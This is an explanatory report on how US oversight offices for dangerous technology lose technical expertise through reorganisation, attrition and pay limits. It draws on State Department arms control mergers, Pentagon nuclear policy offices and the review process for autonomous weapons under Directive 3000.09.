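# Keeping technical experts in government offices that oversee dangerous technology

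## How a government office holds technical expertise and how it loses it

A technical oversight office is a government body whose specialists test, review or set policy for a hazardous technology that others build or run. Examples include the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors; the Pentagon office that judges how new weapons perform in realistic trials; and the institutes that several governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI models. These offices are small compared with the industries they oversee, and their capabilities depend heavily on what a few people know.

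The American nuclear weapons complex is a convenient example of the division of labour. Contractors run the eight government-owned sites day to day and do most of the work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the stockpile. Federal staff keep the functions of oversight, control, integration and decision, and they evaluate the contractors' performance, as GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2023) describes. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress.)

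A federal reviewer of dangerous technology has to decide whether to believe an analysis by people who know the hardware better than the reviewer ever will. To disagree usefully, the reviewer needs to be able to do things like redo the calculation, spot the assumption on which the conclusion rests, or remember a test years ago in which a similar part failed. An office without such people can still hold meetings and issue approvals, but it will tend to approve whatever the builder submits. From outside, these approvals look much like well-founded ones, at least until something goes wrong.

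An office can hire people who gained some of this ability through a degree, but staff develop the rest on the job. Qualification time is the period a recruit needs before doing the specialist work unsupervised. Institutional memory is the knowledge of past decisions, systems and people that staff have only partly written down. Money can help an office fill a vacancy sooner, but it does much less to shorten qualification time.

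### Three pressures, and outright cuts

Reorganisation merges, splits or closes units and changes who reports to whom, and it can do so without changing the headcount. Any harm comes from specialists being placed under managers with no background in their field, from duties that two units each believe belong to the other, and from people leaving because they dislike the new arrangement.

Flat staffing limits an office's supply of expertise, because the headcount, or the ceiling in full-time equivalents (FTEs, each one full-time post's worth of work), stays about the same while the work grows. Growing duties increase the demand for expertise. They can hurt an office even when its budget keeps pace, because new duties often call for skills that the existing staff lack. For example, hiring ten more reactor engineers does little to help an office answer a question about software.

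An outright cut removes posts or people. It is the easiest of these changes to see because it appears in the headcount, so people tend to blame it for problems the other changes caused. But a cut and a badly designed merger need different remedies, since adding posts will not repair the merger.

All four can happen to the same agency at once. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, doesn't oversee dangerous technology, but auditors have documented its case unusually well. GAO's *Recent Federal Workforce Changes at OPM* (2026) found that headcount fell 35% between December 2024 and March 2026 (a cut). OPM also eliminated ten offices (a reorganisation). The division that checks agencies' compliance with personnel rules lost 41% of its FTEs between fiscal 2024 and 2026, while OPM proposed to take over the appeals of laid-off employees, which an independent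 board has handled until now. The agency's 2027 budget request would then keep staffing flat at about 2,074 FTEs, roughly its current, reduced size, while it overhauls the government's hiring and personnel systems, according to Federal News Network's *OPM’s 2027 budget proposal hinges on modernizing federal HR* (2026).

### The routes by which expertise leaves

Retirement is the most predictable way for an office to lose expertise, and the US government is badly exposed to it. About 7% of federal staff are under 30, compared with 22% in the rest of the workforce, according to *New Hiring Initiatives Target Early-Career Talent* (2026). At OPM, the number of employees aged 60 or over fell by 49%, a much steeper fall than in the total. GAO found that 57% of those who left had at least 11 years of service and 18% had at least 31. An agency can foresee most retirements, so how much knowledge it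 loses depends a good deal on whether it has named and trained successors.

Other specialists resign for better pay. The Federal Salary Council, which advises on federal pay, estimated that federal employees earned 24.72% less in 2024 than people in similar private jobs (Government Executive, 2025). That figure is an average over many occupations, and the gap could be far wider for specialists whom a few rich companies are competing to hire.

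Reassignment outside one's field hardly shows up in workforce statistics. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counts a separation when an employee retires, resigns, loses their job, transfers to another agency or dies. If a reorganisation moves a weapons physicist to a budget desk in the same department, that is not counted as a separation. The office still loses the physicist's judgement, and the loss may become permanent after a few years away from the subject.

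Unfilled vacancies are easy to overlook because each departure may be ordinary, and the damage comes from the decision not to replace the person. In 2025 the Social Security Administration recorded 8,146 separations and 91 hires.

Overload can also drive experts out. Those who stay take on the work of those who left and train their replacements. People with the best outside offers can leave most easily, and each departure adds to the load on the rest. This cycle is plausible, and academic studies of turnover have tried to measure how strong it is in practice.

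### An illustration: 100 posts, two years to qualify

A hypothetical office has 100 posts and refills each vacancy immediately. New staff take two years to qualify, and everyone is equally likely to leave. If a share *a* of the staff leaves each year, the person in any given post is qualified only if nobody has left that post in the past two years, which has a probability of (1 − *a*)². At 8% attrition, this probability is 0.92², so about 85 of the 100 staff are qualified. At 20%, it is 0.8², so about 64 are qualified.

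Suppose the work also grows by 30%. In the table, 1 is the load on each qualified person in the 8% office before any growth.

| Attrition | Work | Headcount | Qualified staff | Load per qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100 | 100 | 85 | 1.00 |
| 8% | 130 | 100 | 85 | 1.30 |
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 64 | 1.32 |
| 20% | 130 | 100 | 64 | 1.72 |

Each qualified person in the bottom row carries about 72% more work than one in the top row, although total headcount is the same. Higher attrition and heavier work contribute about equally to the increase, and their effects multiply. Counting supervision would widen the gap, because the office with 20% attrition has 36 trainees for 64 qualified people, about three times as many per qualified person as the office with 8% attrition.

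The two rates are realistic. Pew Research reports 348,219 departures from the federal government in 2025, up 80.8% from the year before, which implies roughly 193,000 in 2024. The 2024 figure is about 8% of the September 2024 headcount of 2,313,216 given in Fox Business' *Numbers show how much Trump has slashed government workforce*. For 2025, GAO calculated a rate of 17.6% across 22 large agencies, counting temporary staff.

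The assumption that posts are refilled instantly is the most obviously wrong. The government's target for average time-to-hire is 80 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*. At 20% attrition, a gap that long leaves four or five posts empty at any time and lowers the number of qualified staff from 64 to about 61. A one-year gap, which could happen in a rare specialism, lowers it to about 52.

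A complete hiring freeze has a delayed effect on the number of qualified staff. After two years at 20% annual attrition, an office that replaces nobody has 64 qualified people, the same number as one that refilled every post at once, because none of the second office's recruits has qualified yet. The frozen office then drops to 51 in the third year and 41 in the fourth, while the other stays at 64. Anyone who judges a freeze by the quality of the office's work in the first year or two will probably underestimate the harm. Once the freeze ends, the office needs another two years before its first recruits can work alone.

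The assumption that everyone is equally likely to leave is also wrong, though it affects the number of qualified people less than one might expect. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) compared probationary staff, who are mostly newcomers but include some newly promoted managers, with all staff at 11 agencies that have health or safety missions. In 2025, 19% of probationary staff left, against 15% of all staff. If total attrition in the invented office stays at 20% but newcomers leave at 30%, the number of qualified people rises slightly, to 66, because more of the people who leave are not yet qualified. If no newcomers leave and total attrition stays the same, the number falls to 60.

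The count doesn't measure experience, so someone with two years in the job counts the same as someone with thirty. If the people who leave are mainly long-serving staff, as with retirements, the office can still have 64 qualified people after losing most of its institutional memory.

### Pay scales, hiring authorities and contracts

The main US civil-service pay scale, the General Schedule (GS), has 15 grades with ten steps in each. Experienced scientists and engineers typically sit in the top three grades. A locality supplement comes on top of base pay: base pay for GS-15 starts at $126,384, according to NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages*, and the same grade starts at $160,836 on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's parallel scale for the Dallas area, NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's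 measurement laboratory.)

The law also caps General Schedule pay at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior political appointees. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* puts that level at $197,200. In Dallas, the last three steps of grade 15 all pay this amount, so a specialist gets no raise for advancing beyond step 8. Some agencies have replaced grades and steps with broader pay bands, which let managers move people up faster, but the top band in the Commerce Department's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) also ends at $197,200. Senior scientific and professional posts have a separate range that reaches $228,000 at agencies with a certified appraisal system, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*.

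In August 2026 President Trump announced a freeze on General Schedule base and locality pay for 2027. MeriTalk reported that without the freeze, base pay would have risen by 3.1% and locality pay by an average of 20.6%. Employees already at the pay ceiling would have gained only if the ceiling rose too. In November unions were still pressing Congress for a 3.8% increase. OPM's *2027 Special Rates for Certain Law Enforcement Personnel* explains that the President directed OPM to use special pay authorities for law enforcement staff. So the government can legally pay one occupation more than the scale allows, and the choice of occupation is political.

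In the competitive service, an agency advertises a post and ranks the applicants under common rules, while the excepted service covers posts outside those rules. A special hiring authority legally allows an agency to skip part of the normal procedure, or to pay on other terms, for a defined kind of post. NIST, for example, can hire experts and consultants at $348.56 to $629.84 a day, though the higher rates within a grade require evidence of the person's private-sector earnings. OPM is also expanding pooled recruitment, in which several agencies pick from one list of qualified applicants. This should save time when hiring project managers, but it is less obviously useful to an office that needs one reactor physicist.

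New federal employees generally have limited job protection for their first one or two years, while they serve a probationary period or, in the excepted service, an equivalent trial period. Since April 2025, the agency has also had to certify, in the last 30 days of that period, that the employee should stay. If the work takes two years to learn, a specialist may spend that whole time without secure employment.

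Fixed-term contracts leave even less time. The first recruit to the U.S. Tech Force, a programme to bring about 1,000 engineers into government for two-year stints, started work in May 2026, according to WTOP News' *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). Two years may be plenty for building software, but in an office where staff take two years to qualify, the contract would run out just as the person became useful, unless they chose to stay. Fixed terms do attract people who would never sign up for a civil-service career, and in a fast-moving field their recent experience may be worth more than long tenure.

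On a secondment, a specialist comes on loan from another employer, who keeps the person's job open. Tech Force resembles this arrangement in that it works with private technology companies, whose managers meet the participants and may hire them afterwards, according to *New Hiring Initiatives Target Early-Career Talent*. Borrowed staff bring current knowledge without the office having to compete much on salary. But in an oversight office, an engineer who hopes to work for a company soon has a reason to be lenient with its product.

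### The 2025 workforce measures

In January 2025 President Trump froze most civilian hiring in the federal government, with exemptions that included national security and public safety, and by June 2026 the freeze had no end date. The deferred resignation programme, which opened the same month, let staff who agreed to resign or retire by 30 September 2025 go on leave and keep their salary and benefits until then. Agencies also dismissed probationary staff and began layoffs, parts of which the courts and later Congress paused. At the 22 agencies that supplied full data, GAO counted about 378,000 departures and 127,000 hires in 2025, a net fall in staff of just over 11%. About 129,000 people left through deferred resignation, while formal layoffs made up less than 2% of departures. This mattered for expertise because staff largely chose for themselves whether to leave, and those with good prospects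 elsewhere had the most reason to accept, though agencies withdrew some approvals to avoid critical vacancies. Talking Points Memo's *House Dems Ready a Plan to Undo DOGE’s Damage to the Federal* cites a Partnership for Public Service analysis showing that departures since the start of 2025 had passed 467,000 by June 2026. *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts* (Heckman, 2026) reports that in July OPM offered deferred resignation again to part of its own staff.

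It is much harder to establish how much skill these people took with them than how many of them left. GAO has listed federal skills gaps as a high-risk problem since 2001, so the cuts cannot have caused all of them. Dawn Locke, the GAO director responsible for this work, told Federal News Network that the effect on agencies' skills remained "an open question", because GAO had not seen the layoff and reorganisation plans that agencies should have by now. She found it hard to imagine that the gaps had not grown. *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess 'extent' of information* (Heckman, 2026) reports that OPM also reduced the available public data at the start of December 2026, when it took two workforce dashboards offline while it reviewed them.

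OPM's director, Scott Kupor, has conceded that "we probably have some skills that we now need to hire back" (Newsmax, *Trump Admin Pushes New Federal Hiring for Tech, Health Roles*, 2026). In August 2026 OPM set a goal that at least 33% of external hires be early-career workers (Newhouse, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*, 2026). By November officials were urging students to join, but *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026) found young people less enthusiastic. Even a successful drive would mostly bring in people who are just starting to qualify for the work.

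### GAO's key practices for reorganisations

GAO's *Government Reorganization* (2018) lists questions that Congress and agencies can use to judge such changes, covering a reform's goals, development, implementation and workforce management. The most relevant question here is whether an agency plans its workforce before any realignment or downsizing, so that it knows which skills it needs before people start to leave. GAO also asks whether the agency has succession plans for key positions, whether it has a recruitment strategy for highly specialised posts, and whether any early-retirement offers or buyouts serve a specific objective. GAO drew the list from its earlier work and had nine outside specialists review the draft questions, but it did not measure how many more experts an agency keeps by following them. Even agencies with a written policy do not always follow these practices. GAO found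 that NNSA's policy on organisational change matched them only in part, and that its July 2022 reorganisation had high-level goals but no specific measures of success. When GAO asked OPM about its office closures and workforce planning for the 2026 review, OPM commented on a draft but supplied none of the requested documents and declined to meet the auditors.

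## The State Department's merger of its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus

The State Department's arms control specialists negotiate limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and assess whether other countries comply. Its nonproliferation staff try to stop these weapons, and the technology for making them, from spreading to more countries or to terrorists. The department has rearranged the bureaus responsible for this work five times since 1999. GAO audited the 2005–2006 merger closely, so there is unusually good evidence of what happened to expert staff. The number of posts hardly changed during that merger.

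For almost four decades, much of this work belonged to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), an independent body set up by the Kennedy administration in 1961. A 1998 law abolished ACDA and gave its functions to the State Department, which in April 1999 opened separate bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation under a new under secretary. In 2000, after Congress raised concerns about verification, the department split off a third bureau to check compliance with agreements. The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the magazine of the diplomats' union, counted a net loss of senior leadership for arms control, because ACDA had had four bureaus. It described the departures after the 2005–2006 merger as "another exodus" of long-serving civil servants, which suggests that many had also left in 1999. GAO's staffing comparison starts in 2004, too late to confirm this.

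### The case for merging

In May and June 2004 the department's inspector general inspected the three bureaus. According to GAO's *State Department* (2009), the inspector general found that lines of authority were unclear and offices competed unproductively. Nonproliferation staff had too much work, while some arms control staff were embarrassed at how little they had. The bureaus were also top-heavy, which left junior civil servants with poor promotion prospects. Five years after ACDA closed, the department had still not written the bureaus' responsibilities into its Foreign Affairs Manual, which sets out what each part of the department does. The inspector general recommended merging arms control with nonproliferation and shrinking the verification bureau into a specialised unit.

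A task force considered the merger but disbanded without agreeing. Secretary of State Colin Powell approved it anyway in December 2004, shortly before he left office, and his successor, Condoleezza Rice, announced it on 29 July 2005. Some members of Congress asked for a hold while they sought more information, but this delayed the plan only briefly, according to Boese's *State Department Announces Reorganization*. The Arms Control Association's *State Department Reorganization Approved* reports that some current and former department officials thought the merger was long overdue, while others thought it was shortsighted.

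The arms control and nonproliferation bureaus merged into the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN). The verification bureau grew instead of shrinking because, according to State officials, Congress would accept the plan only if some offices and duties moved there.

The department gave Congress four objectives for the merger: to focus on threats that had emerged since the attacks of 11 September 2001, combine related offices to reduce inefficiency, make management less top-heavy and eliminate overlap between bureaus. Officials also had internal goals, including keeping experienced staff.

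### GAO's audit

Between September 2008 and July 2009, GAO's auditors compared staffing records from before and after the merger and checked a random sample of at least 10% of the staff listed. They read planning documents, memos and e-mails, and interviewed current and former officials, including all the principal members of the panel that ran the merger. Two analysts independently rated the department against eight key practices for mergers, from an older list than the one GAO published in 2018.

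| The three bureaus in 2004, the two in 2008 | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All staff positions | 440 | 434 |
| Arms control and nonproliferation (later ISN) | 314 | 291 |
| Verification | 126 | 143 |
| Senior executives | 27 | 20 |
| Staff one rank below senior executive | 64 | 80 |
| All higher-ranking staff | 91 | 100 |
| Contractors | 30 | 40 |
| Civil service vacancy rate | 10% | 17% |
| Foreign Service vacancy rate | 17% | 28% |

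The total number of positions barely changed, but more of them were empty. The vacancy rates imply that filled civil service and Foreign Service positions fell from about 322 to 286, or 11%.

The results on top-heavy management were mixed. The department cut seven senior executives but added 16 people at the rank just below, so the higher-ranking group grew. GAO concluded that the department could not demonstrate success because it had never defined "top-heavy" or decided which posts to remove. The growth might even be good for expertise, since most of it was in GS-15 posts, which rose from 56 to 75, and not everyone at that grade is a manager. But GAO's figures do not separate senior specialists from supervisors.

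The merger also did little to match people to work. Two consultants who reviewed the bureaus in May 2006 found that three former nonproliferation offices still had heavy workloads, and many staff believed that the arms control offices now in the verification bureau still had too little to do. ISN had fewer people and new duties, such as intercepting shipments of weapons technology. The department's personnel bureau had completed a workload study in September 2004, in anticipation of the merger, but nobody gave it to the panel.

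A senior official involved in the merger defended it as a way to streamline staffing. Before the merger, three offices with 22 people worked on strategic arms talks with Russia. Afterwards, one office with four people did. The department also cut its multilateral arms control staff from 28 to 18. These reductions would have made sense if the lull in negotiations had lasted, but the United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 2010.

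### Which specialists left, and why

ISN's attrition rate is the firmest evidence on departures. In fiscal 2006, 12% of its full-time civil servants left, the highest rate for the bureau or its predecessors between 2004 and 2008. The department's whole civil service averaged about 8% over that period. If ISN employed roughly 200 civil servants, it lost about 24 that year, compared with about 16 at the department's average rate.

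A bureau-wide attrition rate can be a poor guide to the loss of a rare skill, because even eight extra departures could do a lot of damage if they came from the same office. State officials told GAO that one office had lost nine of its 14 staff because of the reorganisation. That office oversaw US policy on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The losses limited its ability to monitor the IAEA's programme of technical help to member countries. One official listed this office among three that had lost especially large amounts of expertise; the other two handled regional affairs and programmes to secure or eliminate dangerous weapons and materials. These are officials' judgements, and GAO did not test what the remaining staff could still do.

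Turnover among leaders was much higher. Of the 24 office directors and special representatives in the two old bureaus, only five still worked in the under secretary's bureaus in October 2008. At the department's normal attrition rate, about 17 would have remained after four years. Diplomats, who change posts every few years, fill some of these jobs, which explains some of the gap. The bureaus also kept a little of the old knowledge through contractors, since seven of their 38 contractors in 2008 had been on the staff in 2004.

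The way the panel ran the merger gave specialists reasons to leave. The panel at first consisted of four political appointees, none of whom had experience running such a reorganisation. They chose acting office directors without competition, in near secrecy, and passed over several experienced officials. Staff had to say which jobs they wanted before seeing the final job descriptions. In October 2005, 11 ISN employees wrote to senior managers that morale was poor and asked them to suspend the process until there was a full staffing plan. The department then added a career official to the panel and brought personnel staff and lawyers into its discussions, but did not suspend the process. GAO judged that the department had generally followed one of GAO's eight key practices (backing from top leaders), partly followed two and not followed the other five.

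GAO wrote that a lack of confidence in the reorganisation may have contributed to the higher attrition. The 12% figure combines retirements with other departures, some of which would have happened anyway. The department had set no target for keeping experienced staff, so GAO had nothing to measure the result against. GAO's data cover positions, grades and departures but not technical skills.

The causes are even harder to separate for Foreign Service officers, whose posts in the bureaus fell from 48 to 43 while the department was moving diplomats to Iraq and Afghanistan. Many diplomats already regarded arms control as a poor career choice because the regional bureaus rewarded regional expertise. The merger did not visibly help, as ISN had only two Foreign Service promotions between 2006 and 2008.

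### The department's reply and the 2010 reversal

The department agreed with GAO's conclusions and with both of its recommendations, which were to write the bureaus' roles into the manual and to require the key practices in future reorganisations. It finished adding the roles in April 2011, twelve years after ACDA closed. GAO has closed both recommendations as implemented, but its explanation for the second only repeats the evidence for the first and does not show whether the manual ever required the practices.

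In 2010 the Obama administration reorganized the bureaus again, turning the verification bureau into the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance and moving a number of ISN's offices into it (Kimball 2025, *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*). This reversed much of the 2005 merger, since arms control and nonproliferation again had separate bureaus. Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, objected to putting arms control and verification in one bureau, where the people who negotiated treaties would share a chain of command with those who judged whether other countries were keeping them.

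### The 2025 merger and layoffs

In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged the two functions once more, this time with layoffs. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) set out a plan to combine ISN with the arms control bureau, by then called Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability, in a new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. One assistant secretary would replace two, and the organisation charts show five deputies instead of seven. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats would take one of the arms control offices and cover subjects such as AI, autonomous weapons and engineered bioweapons. The under secretary would also oversee counterterrorism and international narcotics and law enforcement, so arms control would compete with much more for the attention of fewer senior people.

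The notification gives staff numbers for the under secretary's bureaus as a group, not for each bureau. From a baseline of 1,099 people, the department planned up to 141 layoffs and counted 104 voluntary departures, a reduction of 22%, compared with 18% for its whole domestic workforce. These were plans, and the department laid off fewer people than the announced maximum of 1,873. On 11 July it began dismissing 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers, according to The Express Tribune's *US State Dept to fire 1,350 staffers in diplomatic overhaul* (2025). Staff losses in arms control alone could therefore be well above or below what the group figures suggest.

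Accounts by people who left suggest that the cuts were very uneven. An anonymous writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2025), a physical scientist with a doctorate, had advised on chemical and biological weapons and managed projects worth more than $50 million before being dismissed. The department had to keep the writer's office on the organisation chart because a statute had created it, but removed virtually all its working-level federal posts. Equivalent offices in the same bureau lost nobody, not even staff still on probation. If this is accurate, the chart was a poor guide to what the office could do. A retired official wrote in the same magazine that the layoffs had "wiped out" offices working on multilateral disarmament and on nuclear problems with Iran and North Korea, leaving nobody who knew how to do the work. The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025) also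 says that the department eliminated a whole multilateral disarmament office. All three accounts come from critics of the cuts, two of whom had worked in the field and had reason to value it highly, but they are specific enough for the department to confirm or refute.

There is a reasonable case for the merger itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, saw the plan as a chance to strengthen the department's arms control work, but warned that important questions remained about money and staff. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary who now runs the enlarged group, told the Senate in March 2026 that the old bureaus were often at odds and that their functions now complement each other. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) credits the new bureau with bringing one civil nuclear cooperation agreement into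 force and completing negotiations on five more. He also reports more than 100 diplomatic requests to stop shipments that could have helped others build illicit missiles. These figures are good evidence that the bureau still functions but much weaker evidence that the merger helped, because DiNanno gives no comparable counts for the old bureaus, and a bureau can complete agreements in one specialism after losing most of its experts in another.

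New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. DiNanno argued that the treaty had no provision for a further extension and no longer served US interests, so its expiry is weak evidence of whether the department had enough negotiators. Any successor treaty would still need people who understand verification. In September 2025 a group of Democratic senators and representatives asked Rubio which nuclear and chemical weapons experts had left, what skills and length of service they had, and which remaining staff had experience negotiating with Russia or China. They requested answers by 20 October in a letter published by the Office of Rep. John Garamendi. A full reply would provide the inventory of lost skills that GAO lacked in 2009.

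## The Pentagon's policy offices for nuclear and autonomous weapons

While the State Department negotiates limits on weapons, the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the secretary's immediate staff at the Pentagon, writes much of the policy for the weapons that the United States keeps. OSD's policy specialists write rules that the armed services have to follow and help decide whether the services may develop certain autonomous weapons, but they do not build or test anything themselves. Under secretaries answer to the secretary, assistant secretaries generally answer to under secretaries, and deputy assistant secretaries are one step lower. Rank matters a good deal in this work because, if the most senior specialist in a subject drops a level, that specialist's advice has to go through one more busy person before a decision is made.

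### Nuclear posts since the Cold War

Late in the Cold War, three high-level offices within the Office of the Secretary of Defense dealt with nuclear weapons: those of an assistant secretary for international security policy, a director of strategic and theater nuclear forces, and an assistant to the secretary for atomic energy. Together they set nuclear strategy, developed the weapons to carry it out, and kept those weapons working. *Assessing the Effects of Organizational Changes within the Office of the Secretary* (Ortiz, 2016), a master's paper by an Air Force major at the Air Force Institute of Technology, traces what happened next.

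After the Cold War, the atomic energy office took on chemical and biological defence and added both to its title, but it gained no extra posts. By 2016 its successor was also responsible for arms control and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction.

The international security policy office, which dated from 1981 and whose staff knew the Soviet Union and Europe well, closed in 1993. Its specialists went to at least five new offices, which opened, closed and changed names repeatedly over the next 20 years. By 2016, five assistant secretaries shared the old office's nuclear duties through ten smaller offices, all of which also had other work.

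An organisation chart in GAO's *Defense Management* (2008) shows an assistant secretary for international security policy just before a 2006 reorganisation, so at least the title came back after 1993. Ortiz gives no count of nuclear specialists before and after each change, so the paper is a better guide to where duties went than to how much skill OSD lost.

### The 2006 reorganisation and the Schlesinger task force

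In September 2006 the Pentagon announced that it would reorganize its policy office to suit the war on terrorism and newer threats, and it finished in August 2007. The number of assistant secretaries rose from four to five, although the total staff did not grow. The reorganization again removed the international security policy post, and the assistant secretary for special operations took on responsibility for "strategic capabilities". According to Ortiz, the special operations post was one of two that handled nuclear and missile defence policy before 2015.

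Congress was uneasy and ordered a review. On this part of the plan, it mainly asked whether strategic capabilities and other new duties would distract the assistant secretary from special operations. GAO's list of the issues Congress raised does not include the opposite risk, that special operations would distract from nuclear policy.

GAO thought the leaders had run the change well, addressing all eight key practices it checked. By contrast, it found that the State Department had generally followed only one of eight in its 2005–2006 merger. Staff listed the jobs they wanted while managers bid for people, and 77% of desk-level officers got their first choice. A leadership team then checked the assignments, partly to keep expertise in the offices that needed it.

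The policy office had not measured how this process affected morale or effectiveness, so GAO called the impact unclear. The office also had not used any measure of workload to divide its staff, before or after the change. It stayed under OSD's ceiling on civilian and military personnel by adding contractors and several other types of government employee. Several officials still said some offices had too few people for their tasks.

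In 2007 the Air Force moved nuclear weapons from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without authorisation. Separately, the military mistakenly shipped fuses for nuclear warheads to Taiwan. Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked James Schlesinger, who had held the same job in the 1970s, to lead a task force on how the whole department handled its nuclear mission. In its 2008 report, which Ortiz quotes, the task force found "a serious lack of attention" to nuclear policy and oversight in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where responsibilities had been "dispersed and downgraded". It recommended a new assistant secretary who would report directly to the under secretary for policy and act as the single advocate for the nuclear mission.

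The handling errors happened in the field, far from the policy offices, so they are weak evidence that closing any particular Pentagon office did harm. The task force's complaint about attention is more convincing because it fits the record of nuclear posts acquiring other duties. It is also compatible with GAO's favourable review in the same year, because GAO judged how leaders had managed the change, while the task force judged how much attention nuclear weapons received afterwards. Leaders can consult everyone and place most people in the jobs they want, yet still put a specialist subject under an official who works mainly on something else.

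### What the 2016 paper can and cannot show

Ortiz read directives, organisation charts, audits and performance reports, and interviewed ten Air Force officers and seven civilians from the Defense Department. Ten of the 17 had worked in OSD. All 17 agreed that the repeated closures and mergers had contributed to a loss of focus. Four said that the offices had taken on more work in the early 1990s without getting more staff.

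Ortiz chose these 17 people for their knowledge of the nuclear mission or of OSD's part in it, and all had held related jobs. Specialists tend to think that headquarters neglects their field. Ortiz was not neutral either, and warns in the paper against letting disarmament groups weaken the nuclear programme. But the 17 also agreed that OSD's staff was bloated and that cuts were long overdue, which makes them harder to dismiss as defenders of their own offices.

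The paper has no numerical data linking the reorganisations to performance. Ortiz looked for some in the department's annual assessments for 2008 to 2015, which contained 663 performance milestones. The under secretary for policy never had more than two nuclear milestones in a year. One counted meetings with allies about nuclear protection, and the other tracked the share of nuclear units that passed their safety and security inspections. In fiscal 2011 the department held 11 meetings against a target of five, and 85.7% of units passed against a target of 100%. These figures are little evidence of whether the policy staff knew their subject, so the department's measures would not have shown any decline in OSD's nuclear expertise over these years.

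### From the 2013 staff cuts to the 2026 grouping

In July 2013 Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter ordered a 20% cut in headquarters staffs. Many of the offices under the deputy assistant secretary for nuclear matters had only one person, so cutting that post would have left no one to do the office's work. Ortiz reports that these offices were exempted after an internal review identified the problem. Each of them could still lose all its institutional memory if that one person left.

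In early 2015 the department created an assistant secretary for strategy, plans and capabilities, who took over nuclear and missile defence policy from two other assistant secretaries. This came close to the single advocate that Schlesinger's group had wanted seven years earlier, though the new assistant secretary also had many other duties. A deputy assistant secretary for nuclear and missile defence policy, one rank lower, worked mainly on the subject.

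The Biden administration then decided to remove that lower post during its own review of nuclear policy. Bugos (2021), in *Defense Department Reorganizes Amid NPR*, reports that Leonor Tomero, who held the post and led the review, was to lose it at the end of September 2021. A new assistant secretary for space would absorb the duties. Richard Johnson, the deputy assistant secretary for countering weapons of mass destruction, took over the review and filled Tomero's role on an acting basis. The Pentagon's spokesman said that new administrations naturally re-examine their structure. Senator Ed Markey objected, mainly because he feared a draft that relied too heavily on nuclear weapons. Tomero had been open to rethinking the size and shape of the nuclear force. The dispute was about the direction of policy, so it offers little evidence either way about technical skill.

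By July 2026 the arrangement had changed again. A staff list from the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) shows one assistant secretary responsible for both policy and programmes in nuclear deterrence and in chemical and biological defence. This official had three deputies: one for nuclear policy and countering weapons of mass destruction, an acting deputy for nuclear matters, and one for defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack. Missile defence had moved to the space policy group, also under an acting deputy. In 2016 nuclear policy and nuclear programmes had belonged to different under secretaries, so the new post joins work that OSD had long kept apart.

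### For and against putting the work together

The 2026 consolidation gathers scattered nuclear duties in one office, which gives the subject a senior person who is answerable for it. But it also adds chemical and biological defence to that office, which divides that person's attention.

Eleven of the 17 people whom Ortiz interviewed said that repeated reorganisations had left offices duplicating each other's work. For example, OSD, the military's Joint Staff and the national laboratories all produced threat assessments. If one office wrote the assessments and consulted the others, those offices could use their specialists elsewhere, which helps when headcount is fixed. In 2008 policy officials gave GAO another argument for merging offices, in this case those for counternarcotics and counterproliferation. They said that drug traffickers and weapons smugglers exploit the same gaps, such as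 unguarded borders, so staff who work on both can share what they learn.

People then working in OSD were less troubled by duplication, and told Ortiz that similar-looking products had different deadlines and readers. There is also a case against mixing subjects, because in the early 1990s the atomic energy office soon gave its new chemical and biological duties priority over the stockpile. Each move also disrupts work, since staff have to rebuild working relationships and relearn who decides what. On this evidence, frequent moves and new duties without new posts seem more harmful than any particular organisational structure. Having an assistant secretary with "nuclear" in the title may well be an improvement on 2015, provided that the arrangement lasts and the specialists underneath have time for nuclear work.

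### The review that Directive 3000.09 requires

The policy office has a more direct role in approving autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. US policy does not prohibit these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Directive 3000.09 governs them. The department first issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). All such weapons must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and some need senior officials' approval.

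A weapon's sponsor must first determine whether the weapon needs this senior review. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by hitting objects such as incoming missiles, and some non-lethal systems used against equipment. Other autonomous weapons go through the review twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
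|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the system, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions |
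| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards and monitoring are in place, and engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
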